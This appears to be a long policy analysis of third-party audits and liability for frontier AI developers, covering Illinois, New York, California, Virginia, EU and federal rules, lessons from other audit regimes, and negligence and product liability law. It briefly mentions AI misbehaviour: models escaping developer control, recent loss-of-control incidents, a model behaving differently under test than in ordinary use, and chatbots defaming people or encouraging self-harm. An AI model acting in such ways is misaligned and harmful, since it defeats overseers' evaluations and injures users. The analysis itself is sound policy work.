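Lawyers' summaries disagree on how many casualties a disaster must involve for the New York law to apply, because the law was amended. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured and says that a model must have cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered. Both figures match the text of June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which summarises the amended law, gives the casualty threshold as more than 50 people, the same as in California and Illinois. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed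 to replace the cost threshold with a revenue test, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the amended law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California.

### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not require an outside evaluator. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk the developers have identified, in addition to their own tests.

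The code lets a developer skip the external tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator early enough, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but a developer might also find no evaluator because it offered unattractive terms.

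Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show this to the Commission in some other way. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The European system requires less formal auditing than the American state laws but gives the regulator much more power over the product.

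The code also differs from the Illinois law in focus. Its external evaluators test what a model can do, but they need not check whether the company as a whole has followed its safety plan, which is the law's main subject.

### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by large majorities from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, both within three weeks of the bill's first amendment in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the law covers.

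The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act covers catastrophic risks from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

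The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Suppose a start-up has already trained a frontier model and its revenue passes $500 million for the first time in 2028. It would have no duty to be audited that year, even if its model were among the most capable in the world. It would qualify at the start of 2029 and would have to hire an auditor from the beginning of April.

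The required framework applies only to a company's frontier models, so the auditor does not have to check how the company handled capable models below the compute threshold. By Kaplan's account, this limit would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### Who can audit, and what they can see

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the act does not name any. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

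These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a favourable report. But the act does not define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue over whether it includes a large consulting contract. It also sets no limit on how many years a company can keep the same auditor, and no waiting period before an auditor's employee takes a job with the developer. Even an auditor with a fixed fee has a reason to avoid offending a client it hopes will rehire it.

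The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. This access is the most important thing the audit adds to the disclosure laws. The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, restricting notes and copies, and imposing confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a stolen copy of a company's security plans would be dangerous, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it harder to compare hundreds of pages of records.

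The Illinois act clearly guarantees auditors access only to documents. It does not mention interviews with staff, access to the model's weights or the right to run new tests. An auditor could argue that some of these are reasonably necessary, and a developer could reply that documents are enough to establish whether it complied.

### What an Illinois audit checks and reports

Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering compliance with the act's requirements, but the text is narrower. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which contains the duties to:

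- publish a frontier AI framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in another section, so the audit does not have to cover them. An auditor can still look at some of the same conduct, because the developer has to follow its framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents.

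If a developer's framework promised three tests for biological dangers before every release and the company ran only two, the auditor would report a material deviation, include the company's explanation and recommend how to prevent a recurrence. If the framework promised only one easy test and the company ran it, the auditor could report substantial compliance. Illinois copied California's list of framework topics almost word for word and, like California, set no minimum standard, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised.

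Illinois requires a little more than checking whether the developer kept its promises. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its safety duties and given them enough authority. An auditor could therefore criticise a company whose safety chief had no power to delay a launch, even if the company never promised that power in its framework. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their method and the kinds of information they reviewed.

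Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. METR's experience with Anthropic shows that such redactions can include the most informative evidence.

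The act is unclear about whether officials can see the whole report. One clause lets them request access "with redactions", but another exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some. If officials can see only what the public sees, they will struggle to judge whether a company has used a claim of secrecy to hide a violation.

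### What happens after a bad audit

To penalize a developer after a critical audit report, the attorney general would have to sue, and could use the auditor's findings as evidence that the developer broke its framework or made a misleading statement. A court could make the developer pay as much as $1 million the first time it broke the law, and as much as $3 million each time after that. The same limits would apply to a developer that failed to commission an audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and it gives no official the power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

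For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the Illinois law covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum penalty is 15 times that share, and the gap in dollars grows with company size. The Illinois penalties are large enough to make paying for an audit more sensible than facing a public lawsuit, but they are unlikely to persuade a company to abandon a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how customers, insurers, journalists and other regulators respond to the published report.

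Illinois has adopted the independent auditor that the Future of Life Institute and Altman wanted in 2023, but has left out the certification, licensing and public testing standards proposed that year. Its audit also has a different trigger from those proposals, since it takes place once a year and looks mainly at what the company has already done. A developer could therefore release a model in February and receive the auditor's criticism of its preparations in December.

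### Rules for the auditors in California and Virginia

Illinois left developers to judge whether an auditor was competent. California has started with rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law on "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in AI risks. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that fails to meet them. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they intend to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations to develop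 or release a model. An earlier version would have given developers some protection in court if such an organisation had certified their model.

The companion law applies to a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can offer audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

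An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit, or accept the work if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests. But legislators weakened it by dropping a provision in earlier versions that would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

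Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the California laws a "first step" towards a system with more required audits, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI also welcomed them, but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally. California's decision to develop auditors before requiring audits makes some sense, since a mandate is of little use without competent auditors. But few firms may invest in becoming auditors until a law guarantees them customers.

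Virginia has moved more slowly. As introduced in January 2026, HB 797 would have had a state technology agency license independent verification organisations, with advice from a new safety board, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The version that became law in April only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and what effect it would have, according to PolicyRisk's summary. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, hopes that the study will lead to a bill in early 2027 to license auditors, though AI developers would not need a licence.

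### The federal testing bill

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal returned to their 2023 idea by introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide information including a model's code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

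The bill would require a developer to cooperate with the testing before release, but it does not quite create a licence, because it does not require the model to achieve a particular result. The department would use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended this sequence, in which the government gathers information before it decides how strict to be. The fine would be far heavier than any in the state laws. A company that ignored the rule for 30 days would owe at least $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation.

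Government testers with access to the weights could examine a model much more deeply than an Illinois auditor with a right to documents. They would also have access to, and perhaps copies of, some of the most valuable files in the industry, so the department would need very good security.

The senators had a new argument after the hacking incidents of 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they wrote to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

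### State evaluators inside the companies

California legislators proposed a much stronger system on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), would amend SB 53 and place evaluators inside large developers. The state would assign them, so a company could not choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. The ASSURE Act argues that the public knows about the recent loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

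Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice a problem during a model's training, whereas an annual auditor might read about it months later. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it.

The bill would also change which companies face the strictest duties. It would define large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of defining them by revenue. A well-funded start-up without sales would be covered, unlike in Illinois. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, notes in the commentary *RTFB* that it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

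The largest change would be to what happens after an alarming finding. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders suspending a model's training, use or release. An official who learned of a serious danger could stop a model, though developers would not need permission for each one, as they would under a licence. Of the state measures, this comes closest to what Blumenthal, Hawley and Bengio's group wanted in 2023.

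Bauer-Kahan has the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Mowshowitz lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have praised the bill. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that it favours the largest companies, and replies that its restrictions fall on those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. His reply is more convincing for the evaluators and emergency orders, which apply to companies that already spend heavily, than for the lower compute threshold, which would bring smaller developers under some of the reporting rules for the first time.

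## Obstacles to compulsory audits

No frontier developer has to undergo an Illinois audit before 2028, so most of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from other fields. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and US law has required audits of public companies' accounts since the 1930s. Researchers in Gujarat, India, have also tested different ways of choosing and paying factory auditors. In all three cases, some audits were incomplete or misleading, for reasons that could also affect audits of AI developers.

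### New York City's bias audits

Employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 must publish a summary of a bias audit every year. The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

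A few months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 trained students look for these audits as a job seeker might, searching employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), covers 391 employers chosen at random from a list made up mainly of leading internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

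The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so one employer might need an audit while another using the same software does not. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

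Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others are required to. The true rate of publication may also have been lower than the study suggests, because its list included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot. A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

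The audits that employers did publish were often incomplete. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 40 women who did not state their sex, the women's rate would really be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with bad results were less willing to publish them.

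The state's review of enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the city was doing little to check whether employers complied with the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had found only one problem at the employers where state auditors found at least 17. Reviewers also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city had chosen the 32 employers it reviewed from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so it was not looking for employers that had published none.

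The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its law applies to the developer, which controls the model, while New York's applies to employers, which mostly lease their tools. The Illinois law also requires developers to send their audit reports to the state, and it is likely to cover only a few well-known companies. But null compliance could still occur, because outsiders usually do not know whether any of a developer's models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

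### No agreed standard

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether audits were technically and institutionally feasible in 2023. One of their main concerns was that auditors had no common standard to apply. If a law requires only that a system be safe or fair, auditors will interpret it differently. If it names a single measure, companies can do well on that measure and neglect everything else. Even trained inspectors with fairly detailed rules can disagree. In one experiment, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation.

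New York twice postponed enforcement of its law, partly because of requests to clarify what an audit had to contain. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the final rules still let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also did not settle whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

Technical standards can take decades to develop. US government researchers began working on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard for fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. The government did not collect ten fingerprints at all its visa offices and airports until 2008. An AI standard could go out of date much sooner. Guha and colleagues also cite an estimate that sending one engineer to standards meetings costs a company more than $300,000 a year, which favours large companies.

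Auditors can avoid the delay by checking whether a company follows its own rules. Accounting firms already do this in cybersecurity, reporting on a company's controls under a standard called SOC 2. Illinois has mostly chosen the same approach for AI. This kind of audit adapts easily to new technology, but a company with weak rules can still pass.

Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They propose that standard-setters fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change as models do. Some of this work has begun. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. In its first standard, AEF-1, the forum asks evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they can publish. These disclosures would help readers decide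 how far to trust an evaluation, but the standard is not a test of whether a model is safe.

The lack of a safety standard is a bigger problem for licensing than for audits that verify a company's claims. A licensing authority has to decide how much risk is too much before it can refuse a licence. An auditor does not need to settle that question to discover that a company left out an unfavourable result or relied on a poor survey. METR found weaknesses of this kind in Anthropic's reports even though there was no official standard.

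### Access to secrets

Deep access makes an audit more informative, but it also gives thieves another target. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law may prevent a developer from sharing some of its data, and export controls may restrict what it can show to foreign nationals.

Companies can also use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. Guha and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. The company appears to have severely limited what the auditor could examine and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Another vendor, Pymetrics, helped frame the questions for the audit of its own tool.

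Local Law 144 made audits compulsory but did not solve the problem of getting auditors access to data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors struggled to get data from both employers and software vendors. The law does not require vendors to commission an audit, although they often hold the information an auditor needs.

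Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. Before a merger, companies may let a separate team examine confidential files in a controlled environment and bar it from decisions where the information would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, along with software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

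A company may still refuse to share something important. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the company has no good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing evidence would have counted against it. Financial auditors already qualify their opinions, or decline to give them, when they cannot get enough evidence. The proposal is a good answer to excessive secrecy because a refusal would damage the company's audit report, but it works only if the auditor can report the refusal publicly.

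### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

A company that chooses its own auditor can reward a lenient one with more work, even if the fee cannot depend on the result, as in Illinois. AI evaluators have another reason to be tactful, because a developer they criticise may not give them early access to its next model.

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. After the stock market crash of 1929, the US government required public companies to have their accounts audited, but for decades it left the accounting profession largely to regulate itself. Enron, a large energy company, hid much of its debt and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so if it had disputed the accounts, it could have lost more in other fees than in audit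 fees.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board sets standards for auditors of public companies and inspects their work. In 2022 it reviewed more than 800 audits.

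Guha and colleagues cite studies that found that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had improved financial audits in the United States and abroad. But the board expected to report deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, although the accounts could still be correct. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, 20 years of public oversight had not made good auditing routine, and companies still chose and paid their auditors.

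Certain industrial plants in Gujarat must have their pollution audited, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. An experiment there changed both practices. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supports research on development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in and around two cities. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also received a bonus for accuracy.

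*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

Guha and colleagues present this trial as evidence for changing who pays auditors. Because plants were randomly assigned, the trial is strong evidence for the whole package of changes, but it does not show how much the source of payment mattered. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also easier than checking an auditor's judgement that a model is safe. Assigned auditors and pooled fees could work for AI, but repeat checks might catch fewer bad reports than they did at the plants.

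There are several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

| Arrangement | Why the auditor has less reason to please the company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays, and a public body inspects the auditor's work | A lenient auditor may be fined or barred | The inspectors must be able to recognise a poor audit |
| An authority assigns auditors and pays them from pooled fees | The company cannot reward or replace its auditor | The authority must find auditors with the right skills |
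| An insurer hires the auditor | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | Insurers must first be willing to cover the risk |
| Government inspectors do the work | They do not need to win business | Governments struggle to recruit specialists |

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They do say that an auditor should avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. If all its clients paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and at least 11 to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers to audit, so audit firms would probably need other clients as well.

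### Too few qualified auditors

Auditors of frontier developers have to understand model testing, computer security and how companies make decisions, and some audits also require expertise in fields such as biology. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations specialising in independent safety assessments of frontier AI together probably had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

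AI companies compete for the same people and can offer them shares as well as high salaries. Governments have found it particularly hard to recruit. According to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for a government.

Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Many experts used to work for the leading developers and still own shares, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but letting other specialists contribute if they disclose their shares. A former employee could, for example, carry out one technical test without deciding what the final report says.

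The shortage of auditors would be more serious if every AI company needed an audit, but Illinois's law will cover only a few large developers. Accounting and security firms could do much of the work with help from specialists. Training can also improve quality. In a randomised trial, health inspectors became more accurate and consistent after extra training and peer review. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide basic audits for all frontier developers, but not the most thorough kind. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between enacting its law and starting the audits. If demand grows faster than the number of competent auditors, some firms will probably offer quick and superficial audits.

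### Cost and the advantage of large companies

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of an audit with "very high uncertainty". An audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and audits that require continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. The developer's staff would also have to spend time finding records and answering questions.

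A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, even a $300,000 audit would cost 6%. Requiring every developer to be audited could therefore discourage new competitors. Illinois avoids most of this problem with its revenue threshold, but the threshold leaves some risky models unaudited.

Licences could create a larger barrier, because a company may have to wait for permission before it can earn anything. Guha and colleagues compare this with medicine, where one study estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. Most of that money pays for research and trials rather than licensing, so the waiting time may be a better comparison. In 2018 the FDA took a median of about ten months to review a standard drug application. Leading AI developers often replace their best models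 within a year, so a similar review could take up much of the time when a new model is most valuable.

Companies can also influence regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues note that several AI companies have supported licensing and might gain from having fewer competitors. Occupational licensing can reduce employment and raise prices, but studies of some previously unregulated health services found that it improved quality.

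Local Law 144 shows that companies can influence an audit law in more than one way. Pymetrics, which had already built its own auditing tool, worked with a political strategy firm to get the law passed. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying then narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Pymetrics may have wanted fairer hiring, and a rule can be good even if a company profits from it. But legislators should be careful about definitions and exemptions, since a company can publicly support an audit law while lobbying for wording that excludes its products.

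The concern that regulation shields large companies from competition is weaker when a law applies only to them. An annual audit that costs a leading developer $1 million and its smaller rivals nothing is unlikely to keep those rivals out of the market. A licence that every developer needs before training a capable model could exclude them much more easily.

### Changes between audits

A yearly audit can quickly go out of date, because a developer may release several models before the next audit or change an existing model without telling outsiders. The developer may also run many copies of a model together, which can make them more capable than one copy.

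Models that only employees use are even harder for outsiders to follow. Brundage and colleagues found that independent assessors typically could not see these systems or how a company used them. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, but this check may come months after the company started using a model.

Guha and colleagues warn that requiring a full audit after every change could also discourage developers from making quick improvements, including ones that fix a safety problem. A law could instead require a new audit only after a material change, but there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material. Auditors would spend their time on routine updates if the threshold were too low, while too high a threshold could let a developer make a model much more capable through a series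 of small changes without triggering an audit.

Automated monitoring could help auditors decide when to look more closely. Brundage and colleagues mention an early project called stampr-AI, which repeatedly queries a public model and looks for changes in its characteristic pattern of answers. This could reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the update was dangerous. It also would not work for a model that outsiders cannot query. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so even a well-timed audit can give false reassurance.

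The year-round evaluators proposed in California's ASSURE Act could catch changes sooner than a yearly audit, but they would cost more. They might also find it harder to criticise the developer's employees after working alongside them for months. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

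## When existing law makes an AI developer liable

A person harmed by an AI model can sue its developer in an American court under existing tort law, which requires companies to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that no statute exempts software from this duty. By December 2026, families, crime victims and state governments had sued chatbot companies, but most of the rulings decided only whether a case could continue.

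The view that developers were exposed to liability from the start owes much to Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. With Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, he wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer on the claims developers could face, from negligence to public nuisance. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) concluded that frontier developers "already have considerable liability exposure". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more specifically that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. Because he worked on all three, they don't independently support one another. They also leave many questions open, partly because each of the 50 states has its own tort law.

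### What a claimant must prove in negligence

A negligence claim has five elements, and the claimant must show that each is more likely true than not:

- duty: the developer owed the claimant a legal duty to take care;
- breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have;
- factual cause: the harm would not have happened without that failure;
- proximate cause: the legal link between the failure and the harm is close enough, which usually depends on whether the developer could have foreseen harm of that kind;
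- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Suppose a developer skips a standard test on a model that steers a warehouse robot, and a fault in the model makes the robot run over a worker. The developer clearly owes the worker a duty of care, because the injury is physical and a collision is an obvious risk of a badly steered robot. But the worker must also show that a reasonable developer would have run the test, and that the test would have revealed the fault in time to fix it.

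The duty applies only in limited circumstances when the harm is purely financial or emotional, with no physical injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot whose sexualised conversations cause a child severe distress. He argues that neither victim would have a claim under current negligence law, and calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". Consumer protection law may help some of these victims, but it varies from state to state.

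If a company violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence that the company breached its duty of care, a doctrine called negligence per se. Obeying the law is usually not a complete defence, because a court can decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

### How much care the law requires

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner was negligent if

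B < P × L.

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a series of tests would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The tests would prevent an expected loss of

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

If they cost $50 million, a reasonable developer would run them. If they cost $150 million, skipping them would not be negligent, and victims of the disaster would have no negligence claim for that omission. L includes the losses of everyone the developer puts at risk, including strangers. B includes non-monetary burdens, so a safeguard that is cheap to install still adds to B if it makes a model refuse doctors' legitimate questions.

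The probability is hard to estimate. The $50 million tests are worth running only if they lower the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point, and experts could easily disagree about whether they do. Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonable company would have done, rather than to calculate, and jurors hear evidence about what other companies do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. But a company can still be negligent when its competitors are equally careless. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

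One of the few rulings to decide a case against an AI developer shows how a claimant can fail to prove a breach of duty. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and the host had not shown what else it should reasonably have done. The court reasoned that if every false answer counted as negligence, OpenAI would be strictly liable. The ruling does not mean that a warning is always enough, because the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it, so the host suffered little harm.

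A claimant who alleges deliberate wrongdoing needs different evidence. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over what its AI had written about him, and alleged that the company had deliberately biased the model against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he got this allegation from the chatbot. In July 2026 the judge thought it too early to dismiss that possibility, but did not decide the new legal questions. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, because the model may have made it up.

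A developer's own files usually contain better evidence of what it did. A claimant whose case survives the first stage can demand internal test results and messages, but this is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting the jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide. He also warns that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate dangers or write them down, because a claimant could use the records against them.

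### Product liability and its tests

Product liability applies to businesses that sell defective products. Parts of it are strict, meaning a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, although the rules vary by state. Claims fall into three main groups, and courts commonly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective.

| Kind of claim | Test | A possible argument about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
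| Manufacturing defect | The item departed from the maker's own design | Hard to make, because a flaw usually affects every copy of the model |
| Design defect: consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Users do not expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm |
| Design defect: risk and utility | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented more harm than it cost | The chatbot could have ended the conversation and directed the user to help |
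| Inadequate warning | The maker failed to give a reasonable warning of a foreseeable danger | The company did not tell parents that the safeguards could fail in long conversations |

The risk-utility test closely resembles the Hand formula, but it focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. The consumer-expectations test can be easier for a claimant, who may not need to explain what the engineers should have done. It works less well for new technologies, because ordinary people may have no settled expectations about their safety.

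### Whether a model is a product

None of these tests applies unless the court treats the AI system as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, for which a claimant must prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues found the same tendency in 2024, except where the software was part of a physical product such as a car. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court had clearly resolved the question by 2026.

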